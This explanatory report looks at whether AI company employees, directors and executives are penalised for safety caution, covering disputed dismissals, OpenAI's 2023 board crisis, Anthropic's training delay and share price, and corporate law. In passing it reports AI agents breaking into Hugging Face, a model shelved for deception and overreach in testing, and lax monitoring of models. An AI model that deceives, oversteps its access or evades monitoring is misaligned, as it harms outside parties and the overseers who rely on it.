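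Joshua Achiam's criticism of OpenAI was a better test of whether employees are punished for speaking up. In October 2025 Achiam led OpenAI's mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. After Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the three-person non-profit Encode, accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics, Achiam wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to "my whole career" (Fortune (2025)).

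Achiam stayed at OpenAI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later disbanded the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The new title might be a promotion, a sideways move, or a way to take the team from him because of his criticism. Platformer doesn't link the change to the criticism, and companies often reorganise teams, so it would be wrong to count this as a penalty. If it was one, though, a count of dismissals would miss it.

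Two of OpenAI's heads of preparedness, who managed the most catastrophic risks, also left the role without a public announcement. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then stepped down in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, which he described as a welcome return to hands-on work (Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). An outsider who saw only his job titles might have mistaken the move for a humiliating demotion.

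### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with dire warnings about where AI was heading. The Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, although the agents were OpenAI's. His resignation attracted attention well outside the industry, including from lawmakers. Anthropic employees publicly supported him, which was somewhat riskier than signing a letter alongside their managers. But supporting a colleague whose alarm is partly about a rival's accident is easier for employees than supporting one who accuses their own employer of causing an accident.

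Coxon chose to give up his job, so the loss isn't retaliation unless Anthropic pushed him out. The effect on his reputation is harder to classify. Someone who resigns publicly can look like a hero to people who share their fears and an alarmist or attention-seeker to others. Research on managers who used poison pills found a similar split between analysts and fellow executives.

If other researchers say that Coxon has overestimated the danger, they are having the debate he asked for. But if they attack his honesty and a company then declines to hire him, he has been penalised for speaking. This would be retaliation only if Anthropic were behind the attacks. Wang has accused OpenAI of something similar, writing that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. No public evidence confirms this, and OpenAI has praised the three for their contributions.

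Publicity also partly protects people. If a company attacks a well-known critic, many people see the attack as confirming the critic's story, and a well-known critic can find new work more easily. An employee who objects and leaves quietly has neither advantage.

### What people did next

The best-known people to leave after these disputes have mostly found new work or funding:

| Person | How they left | What came next |
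|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google says she resigned; she says it fired her | Founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google fired her | Joined Hugging Face |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI fired him | Wrote a widely read essay on AI and started an investment fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned from OpenAI | Founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
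| Jan Leike | Resigned from OpenAI | Joined Anthropic to work on alignment |

Aschenbrenner almost certainly became richer than he would have as a researcher. Leike had complained that his OpenAI team was struggling to get computing power, despite a promise of 20% of the company's total, but he could continue the same kind of work at Anthropic. These people seem to have recovered faster than the whistleblowers in the fraud lawsuits.

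Employees who succeed after leaving may still have been penalized. As a fund manager, Aschenbrenner has no say in how OpenAI protects its secrets, which was the subject of his memo. Gebru's institute can publish freely, but it can't examine a Google model before release. If the person was right about the risk, the company also loses, and perhaps the public does too.

The table also includes only people who became well known. A junior researcher who lost a job after a similar argument would have no podcast interview or foundation money, and probably wouldn't appear in any list. Balesni, Korbak and Wang lost their jobs only two months ago, so it is too early to say how they will fare. Their scarce skills and famous case should help, but another AI company may hesitate to hire people whom OpenAI has accused of mishandling secrets, even if it doesn't believe the accusation.

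### How common punishment is, and how many people stay quiet

At least one AI company has probably punished an employee for pressing a safety concern. Aschenbrenner's account, if true, would be enough on its own to show this. But no court or regulator appears to have publicly found that safety concerns caused any of the eight dismissals. Federal investigators did make such a finding in the case of the Amtrak employee who complained about a contractor's concrete tests.

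Eight disputed dismissals in six years is a small number compared with the workforce of the leading AI companies, which Wang's guess about the letter implies is between about 14,000 and 17,000 people. But most of those people have never pressed for anything that would cost their employer much, and nobody outside the companies knows how many have. The eight would be 0.4% of them if 2,000 had done so, and 8% if only 100 had. The number of cases is also uncertain, because some of the eight may have deserved dismissal and other people may have left quietly with a settlement.

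Five of the eight worked at OpenAI. This may mean OpenAI treats critics worse than its rivals do. It may also mean OpenAI hired more outspoken people, let them post more freely, or had more reporters watching it.

The evidence that people stay quiet is stronger in one respect, because dismissals can frighten staff even if the company had good reasons for them. Suppose a researcher would lose $3 million in unearned shares if fired, and thinks that sending a blunt memo carries a 1% risk of that, for an expected cost of $30,000. If three colleagues then lose their jobs for reasons the researcher can't verify, and the perceived risk rises to 5%, the expected cost rises to $150,000. Uncertainty about what could get them fired is enough to raise the perceived risk, even if the researcher doesn't think OpenAI is lying.

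Balesni, Korbak and Wang wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They knew those colleagues well, but they also had an interest in making that claim. Thezvi noticed that OpenAI employees had not commented on the dismissals, which could reflect fear or ordinary caution about a colleague's private affairs. A better sign would be whether people at OpenAI keep criticising it in public, as Korbak did, and whether its researchers still answer METR's questions without asking a lawyer first.

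## What has happened to AI company leaders who put safety ahead of speed?

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed.

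When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, they accused him in their public statement of not being "consistently candid" with the board and didn't mention any danger from a model. Many people still remember the firing as a fight over safety that the cautious side lost.

### Candour or safety?

Several of the people involved testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. Toner said the events leading to Altman's firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him, and that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, RTÉ reported. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief at the time, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite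 (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

Each side's lawyers chose testimony that helped their case. Musk's wanted jurors to distrust Altman, while OpenAI's played a recording of McCauley to show that the company's leaders had thought they needed huge outside investment (The American Bazaar (2026)). But the directors' account of their motive fits what others had said earlier. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive during the crisis, wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. According to OpenAI's summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, the cause was a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace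 of development. TIME reported that WilmerHale found Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Safety and candour overlapped, though, because directors need reliable information to judge whether a model needs more testing. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. At the trial, she said that she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that this hadn't surprised her because she was used to the board knowing little.

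The removal was therefore only indirectly a costly safety precaution. The directors were trying to restore their ability to oversee the company, including its safety. Nobody has shown that they were trying to stop or delay a particular model. Their loss of three seats is better evidence of what can happen to directors who challenge a popular chief executive than of what happens to those who order a delay.

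### Helen Toner's paper on costly signals

A dispute that began a few weeks earlier was more about caution. In October 2023 Toner published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. *Decoding Intentions* examines how outsiders can tell whether governments and companies mean what they say about AI. It suggests looking for costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender would be hurt by if they didn't follow through. For example, a company's promise to be careful is easier to believe if the company gives up sales to keep it.

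One example was Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that had held back its first Claude model until another company released a similar product. The paper, co-written by an OpenAI director, praised this delay and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's most successful launch, ChatGPT, appeared to have set off at other companies.

Altman complained to Toner and told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. According to a person familiar with Altman's thinking quoted in *The New Yorker*, Altman accepted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed but denied trying to manipulate the board.

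In both accounts, then, Altman tried to remove a director. If the paper was the reason, this was an attempted penalty, though not necessarily for caution. Many chief executives would object to a director who publicly praised a rival, whatever the subject. We don't know whether Altman would have been as angry about a paper that praised Anthropic for moving faster than OpenAI.

The dispute also gave Toner a personal reason to want Altman gone, which his supporters could hold against her. But the dispute can't explain the whole vote, because Sutskever had been collecting evidence long before the paper came out.

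### Why three directors lost their seats and one didn't

OpenAI's non-profit board chose its own members, so no shareholder could vote these directors out, and the board had almost complete legal power over the company. The directors lost because nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors could have kept their seats, but the company might have had almost no staff left.

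D'Angelo voted the same way as the other three directors and kept his seat, so the vote alone can't explain why they lost theirs. He helped negotiate Altman's return, and a board with one member from each side of the earlier dispute was easier for everyone to accept than an entirely new one. With only four directors, it is impossible to separate these factors from their personalities or earlier quarrels.

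How the directors removed Altman may have mattered as much as the decision to remove him. They gave the staff almost no explanation and told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. Toner has said they kept quiet because Altman would have worked to undermine them if he had found out. Even if she was right, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who wouldn't say what he had done. Some of the anger at the board was about that silence, and the directors might have faced less backlash if they had explained their decision better.

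The outcomes differed greatly from person to person. Toner stayed at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and became its interim executive director in 2025. McCauley has been much less visible, so it is hard to say how the episode affected her. Sutskever lost his influence at OpenAI, left in May 2024, and founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion the following year. At the trial, he said his remaining stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News.

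Toner and McCauley mainly lost power over OpenAI, one of the world's most important AI companies. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they argued that companies like it can't reliably govern themselves under pressure to make profits. The new board had already given Altman back his seat when two of its directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine that they had found him "highly forthcoming".

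### Anthropic's delay and its share price

Dario Amodei appears not to have been penalized for announcing a delay of at least six weeks in November 2026. He kept his job, and Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to $106.45 (WPXI). That one-day rise does not establish that investors reward caution.

Economists would test this with an event study, which compares a stock's return with what it would probably have been without the news:

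abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The numbers a and b describe how the stock usually behaves, and b is above 1 for a stock that swings more than the market. Researchers estimate both from a long stretch of ordinary trading, often 100 days or more. They then check whether the abnormal return is large compared with the stock's usual daily swings. The method works only if the news was a surprise, the researchers know when it came out, and nothing else important happened to the company at the same time.

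Anthropic fails nearly all of these conditions. It had listed on 19 November, so the stock had traded on only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate a and b. The remaining option is to compare its rise with other rises that day, which Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) and Salina Post's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) recorded. The answer depends heavily on the choice of comparison:

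| Comparison | Rise on 30 November | Anthropic's rise minus this |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | 0.7% | 15.2 points |
| Nasdaq Composite index | 1.5% | 14.4 points |
| Micron (memory chips) | 6.7% | 9.2 points |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 7.4% | 8.5 points |
| Seagate (data storage) | 10.6% | 5.3 points |

None of these is a proper match. The indexes contain many non-AI companies, and Alphabet had its own good news, an investment bank's praise for its latest Gemini model. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reported that AI stocks in general were recovering from a sell-off. Anthropic had fallen further than most, dropping below its $83 offer price the week before.

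The stock was also very volatile. It opened at $111.50 on its first day, touched $73.85 on 25 November, and reached $121.04 by 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). If its ordinary daily swing was 10%, which is only a guess, its return would differ from the expected return by at least 14.4 points on roughly 15% of days, even with no news.

### Other news that day

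Index funds had a reason to buy Anthropic's stock that had nothing to do with safety. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explained ten days earlier. The stock rose about 11% on the Friday before Anthropic's CEO announced the training delay and was up more than 3% before Monday's opening, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). That story was published 14 minutes before Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, so some of Monday's rise may have come before most investors had heard about the delay.

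The shares were up about 7% at the opening and climbed roughly another 8% during the day. The later rise may have come from investors taking a few hours to digest a long essay, but buying by index funds would explain it at least as well. However, joining an index doesn't guarantee a gain. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July (The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026)).

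Investors had other news to react to. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated report, lists an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annual revenue rate could reach $89.1 billion in December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. It counts that estimate and the MSCI purchases as good news and the delay as bad news. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Some investors might have taken the rumours as a sign that its technology was far ahead.

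The most serious problem is that investors already knew about the delay. Anthropic had disclosed in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of the listing, that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). An event study should start when investors first learn something, but in October there was no public share price to study. Anthropic later sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The delay clearly didn't deter buyers, though they might have paid a little more without it.

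Tech Trenches, the hostile blogger who also noticed the earlier disclosure, wrote that the market had not treated the six-week delay as a cost. The share price isn't enough to show even that, because the shares could have closed far higher for other reasons even if the delay had cut the company's value by 3%.

Investors might have liked the delay because better security protects the company's most valuable property, and because a company that can wait may be further ahead than its rivals realise. By the reasoning in Toner's paper, the signal is believable because the company gives something up by waiting. Amodei also writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. That would be a reward for caution, but he is describing his own company and gives no figures.

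### The release that OpenAI cancelled

The people involved in OpenAI's decision on 28 September to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra had much less protection than Amodei. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at handling complex jobs alone (Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the deception and overreach that testers had found (TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

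The timing was awkward because OpenAI was holding its annual developer conference the next day. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons. OpenAI lost time and an announcement, but it hoped to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it could keep much of the work.

OpenAI slowed an earlier Astra model in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model because of the risk of cyberattacks. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its *Preparedness Framework*. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if the company followed its stated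 safeguards.

No public report links the Astra decision to a penalty for Jain or for the researchers whose concerns led to it. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't follow the careers of researchers the company hasn't named, and two months is too short for a missed promotion or a shrinking team to show up. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang at about the same time, but the public dispute over those dismissals is about outside contacts and an executive's email, not Astra.

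Pressing for this halt was probably also safer than usual. The researchers had two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse than its predecessor. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. Altman had just backed Anthropic's call for the industry to slow down. A manager who released a deceptive model in those conditions would have taken a larger personal risk than one who stopped it. The same researchers might have found it much harder to press for a halt in a quieter year, with weaker evidence and a chief executive who wanted to launch.

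### Too costly, or too small to matter?

Critics of such delays usually point to competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and says China probably wouldn't slow down either. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead if the Chinese companies kept going.

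Most of the industry's anger, however, was about the law Amodei proposed in the same essay. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out newcomers. That argument is not an objection to Anthropic delaying its own model.

The other group of critics thinks six weeks is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay at one company slows the field by much less than six weeks, because that company's other research continues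 and so does everyone else's.

Tech Trenches compares the delay with an earlier, much longer one that got far less attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead. Anthropic had also released two new models ten days before its stock market listing, so the training delay didn't affect the products that earn money this quarter. But the company has made other sacrifices. It has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and it is moving more than 100 people, including senior technical leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

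The second kind of criticism is probably more painful for Amodei personally. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company, spoke to them. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics wanted more caution, so the damage to Amodei's reputation isn't a penalty for being cautious. It could even encourage him to order a longer delay.

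### Who can remove the person who orders a delay

Amodei could order six weeks with little fear for his job, and the reason is mostly the way Anthropic divides its votes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares, three of which matter most here:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | What it means for leaders who back a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | These directors answer to trustees with no financial interest in the company |
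| F | The seven co-founders, through a shared company | 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining directors | Investors can't vote out directors whom the founders support |
| A | Public investors, employees and the founders | The other 49.9% of those votes | Investors can object or sell, but can't win a vote against the founders |

Only the board can dismiss the chief executive, so investors who opposed the delay would have to persuade the trustees to appoint directors who would do it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the arrangement makes it harder for shareholders to vote directors out.

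Amodei is not fully protected. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the founders' 50.1%, so four of the other six could outvote him, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust could also replace most of the board. But trustees whose job is to hold Anthropic to its mission are more likely to remove a chief executive for recklessness than for a delay. Amodei therefore risks less by being cautious than he would at a company where ordinary shareholders choose the whole board.

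Amodei can still lose money. He holds about 245 million shares, counting some stock options, so each 1% fall from the price before the announcement would cost him about $225 million on paper. That is far more than a manager could lose, though he would still have many billions of dollars. His stake also gives him a reason to avoid delays that would seriously hurt the company. The seven founders together own roughly 9% of the shares, so if a delay destroyed $10 billion of value, they would lose about $900 million and the other shareholders would lose the rest.

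Jain does not have the votes or shares to resist a determined chief executive. If Altman had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra, he could have overruled the safety team and replaced Jain with someone more agreeable. A manager in that position needs the chief executive to want the precaution, or at least to fear the consequences of refusing it.

Directors are somewhere in between, and their risk of being penalized depends on who appoints them. Ordinary shareholders can punish directors for a costly delay, as they appear to punish those who adopt poison pills. It is harder to persuade a trust to do the same, so a director appointed by a trust might face a greater risk for approving a rushed release than for delaying it. But Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so a trustee who pressed too hard for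 caution could lose the support of the others.

The trust's majority also depends on its seats being filled. In early October, before the listing, one of its four seats on the seven-member board was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, so the trust's directors couldn't have forced a delay on him by themselves until the trust filled the empty seat.

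Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that handles board nominations, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust elects its own directors whatever the committee thinks, but a director who wanted to stay on good terms with the founders would have a reason to be careful. When most of the founders have gone, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, so directors will have longer to recover from an unpopular decision before their next election.

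These rules protect caution only if the people with the votes want to be cautious. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's shares with those that give other founders control of their companies. An executive who urged a founder with that much power to be cautious could not appeal to anyone else in the company.

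OpenAI's directors had stronger formal powers in 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have now, and they still lost. If directors appointed by the trust ordered a delay that the founders opposed, Anthropic's staff would have to decide whom to follow. Many of them own shares, and nearly all could find work at a rival. They might well side with the directors, since many joined because of the company's safety promises, but nobody has tested this. Anthropic's chief executive has supported all of the company's known delays.

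Investors who can't outvote the founders can still make a delay personally expensive for the people who ordered it by suing them.

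## What protection does the law already give?

American courts give directors a lot of room to make decisions that cost money, so a shareholder who sued a board for delaying a model by six weeks would probably lose, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Employees have less protection, because in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, an employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A dismissed researcher therefore has to find a specific rule that protects what they did.

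### How a court would treat a delay

Suppose a company's safety team tells the board that a new model might help someone design a weapon, and the finance chief says a six-week delay would cost $100 million. The directors read the test results, ask whether a limited release would be enough, and vote to wait. The tests turn out to be wrong, a rival signs several large customers during the delay, and a shareholder sues the directors for the $100 million.

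OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware companies. A court applying Delaware law would start from the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors without a conflict of interest acted on an informed basis and in good faith. A shareholder challenging a safety delay would have to overcome that presumption with specific facts, for instance that several directors owned part of a rival, or that the board was grossly negligent in informing itself. Without such facts, the judge would consider only whether the delay had a rational business purpose, not whether it was wise. Avoiding lawsuits from accident victims would easily qualify.

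The case might not even get that far. The company lost the revenue, so the claim belongs to the company. A shareholder who wants to bring it normally has to ask the board to sue first, or show that at least half the directors couldn't consider the request fairly.

Courts have protected much odder business decisions than taking a costly safety precaution. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, an Illinois case from 1968, the president of the Chicago Cubs baseball team refused to install lights for night games, partly out of concern for the neighbourhood. A shareholder sued, claiming that this was losing the team money. The court dismissed the suit because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

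Directors can lose this protection by deciding carelessly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without a valuation study. A board that cancelled a launch after one alarming phone call might lose the protection for the same reason.

The board in the example has read the evidence and considered an alternative, and it can also rely on its experts. Delaware's corporate statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from staff or outside advisers, if the company chose the advisers with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the competence of those reporting. A director who can't interpret a weapons test may therefore accept the safety team's reading of it. The same protection applies to a director who relies on a report that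 the model is safe.

Courts should also review a product delay more leniently than a poison pill, because they have no reason to suspect that directors who delay a product are trying to keep their board seats.

### Who pays if the directors lose

Even careless directors rarely pay damages. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed exculpation, a charter provision that frees directors (and, since 2022, officers) from paying damages for some breaches of duty, including gross negligence. If the company's charter has such a provision, the shareholder in the example would have to prove disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law to collect anything from a director.

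The company can also agree to indemnify directors, which means paying their costs. It must pay their legal expenses if they win. But when a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, the company generally can't cover a settlement or damages, because it would be paying itself. Insurance can cover those instead. For example, insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement of a suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people.

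Executives who order a delay have somewhat weaker protection than directors who vote for one:

| Protection | Director | Chief executive or other officer |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | Applies | Probably applies, though courts have said less about it |
| Reliance on experts | The statute protects it | The statute mentions only directors |
| Exculpation | Covers careless decisions if the charter provides for it | Doesn't cover suits on the company's behalf |
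| Indemnity | Covers legal expenses, but not usually damages owed to the company | The same |
| Insurance | Can cover damages that the company can't | The same |

The gap in exculpation matters because a suit over lost revenue would normally be brought on the company's behalf. A chief executive who ordered the six-week delay would therefore depend more than a director on the business judgment rule and on having kept a record of the reasons. Both directors and officers could still be sued.

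### How a public mission changes the duties

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet their duties in balancing these interests if their decision is informed, free of conflicts, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. This gives a board that delays a model something close to a safe harbour, and its directors don't need to argue that the delay will eventually make money.

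The statute equally protects a board that weighs the interests differently and launches. People harmed by the company can't sue to enforce this balancing of interests. Shareholders can, if together they own at least 2% of the company or, where it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million. Two percent of Anthropic would cost more than $30 billion, so its listing in November made these suits far easier to bring. Shareholders could use them to challenge too much caution or too little.

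Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has influence through its power over board seats, but it doesn't change directors' duties to the company. Those duties are the same whether the trustees or investors elect a director.

OpenAI accepted stricter rules in October 2025, when it needed two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. The company had first proposed to end its non-profit parent's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) instead leaves the non-profit in control. The non-profit appoints and removes the business's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. OpenAI also promised that within a year at least two of the non-profit's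 directors would not sit on the business's board.

Another commitment goes further than ordinary public benefit law by requiring the business's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. In the example, the $100 million would be legally irrelevant, and a director who thought the danger justified a delay would have a duty to vote for the delay.

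Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the non-profit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed. The commitments would give a future board a better legal argument than the 2023 board had, but they can't stop the staff from threatening to leave.

### Directors at Google and Meta

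Alphabet and Meta are ordinary companies, with no stated public benefit for directors to balance against shareholders' financial interests. Their directors can still delay a model for safety, but they should be able to explain why the delay is good for the company, perhaps because an accident would drive away customers. Courts rarely question such explanations.

A director of a conventional company who openly put the public ahead of shareholders would have weaker legal protection. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist had adopted a poison pill, a defense against takeovers, to preserve its public-service culture. A Delaware judge cancelled it because directors of a for-profit company can't pursue a policy that they admit isn't meant to increase its value for shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so one of its directors could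 defend a delay as good for the public, an argument that a Google director would be wise to avoid making on its own.

Diversified investors do little to change this. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta might do to other companies its investors own. The court dismissed the case because directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in Meta, regardless of what else they own. Large index funds may have a financial interest in preventing AI accidents, but Meta's directors have no legal duty to protect the funds' other investments.

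### When too little caution creates liability

Directors can also face suits for failing to look for danger, under a duty of oversight named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, which applies the duty to AI systems that improve themselves, directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board, or if they have a system and knowingly ignore its warnings. Either breach counts as bad faith, so exculpation doesn't protect them.

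In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. The suit alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for food safety, even though a food safety failure could obviously destroy the company. A suit against Boeing's directors made a similar complaint about aircraft safety.

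Exculpation therefore slightly favours caution. Directors don't have to pay damages for carelessness, which is usually what a shareholder alleges when complaining that the board delayed for no good reason. They might have to pay if the complaint is that the board ignored a known danger, because that is an allegation of bad faith.

But these suits are hard to win. The shareholder has to show that directors knew they were failing in their duty, and judges assess the board by what it knew at the time, which leaves less room for outcome bias. After hackers used SolarWinds software to break into customers' systems, Delaware courts dismissed the claims against the company's directors for lack of evidence of bad faith. Stanford Law School notes that no court has yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as the kind of critical risk that food safety was for Blue Bell.

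Since a 2023 decision about McDonald's, executives have also had a duty of oversight within their own areas. That duty could matter at OpenAI. According to a letter from House Democrats, reported by Constantin, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If that is accurate, a shareholder would want to know whether anyone told the board. The shareholder would still have to prove bad faith, and an executive who considered the warning and honestly judged it mistaken would have a good defence.

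Delaware courts are more willing to find bad faith when directors knowingly let a company break the law than when they take a business risk. This matters more now that California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework calls for a pause, a director who votes for one can point to a legal obligation. But this also gives companies a reason to write frameworks that rarely call for a pause.

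### Risks that remain for directors

The business judgment rule gives little protection to people who had a personal interest in the delay they chose. If a founder controls two AI companies and holds back a model at one while the other launches a competing product, the founder may have to prove that the delay was fair to the first company, which is a much harder test. A director who merely owns shares in the delaying company does not normally have a conflict, because the director loses money along with the other shareholders.

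Companies also have to be honest with investors about delays. Even a board with an excellent reason to wait can't tell investors that the launch is on schedule, and it can't describe a delay as a safety measure if the model simply performed badly. *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder et al., 2026) lists suits accusing AI developers of misleading investors and customers about what their systems can do and what risks they carry. Anyone who sold shares after learning of an unannounced delay could face an insider trading case.

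A delay may also break a contract, such as a promise to supply a customer with a model by a certain date. The company would normally pay for that itself. Fontenot and colleagues write that directors and officers aren't usually personally liable for a company's violations unless they took part in the wrongdoing or completely neglected their supervisory duties.

None of these defences can keep a director on the board. Under Delaware's default rule, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without proving wrongdoing. If the board is split into groups with staggered terms, they usually need a good reason, but they can still decline to re-elect the director when the term ends. A board can also dismiss its chief executive at any time without proving wrongdoing, subject to any severance the contract promises.

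### What California protects

The most relevant American law for employees is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify at the time, but other leading companies have probably passed the threshold since.

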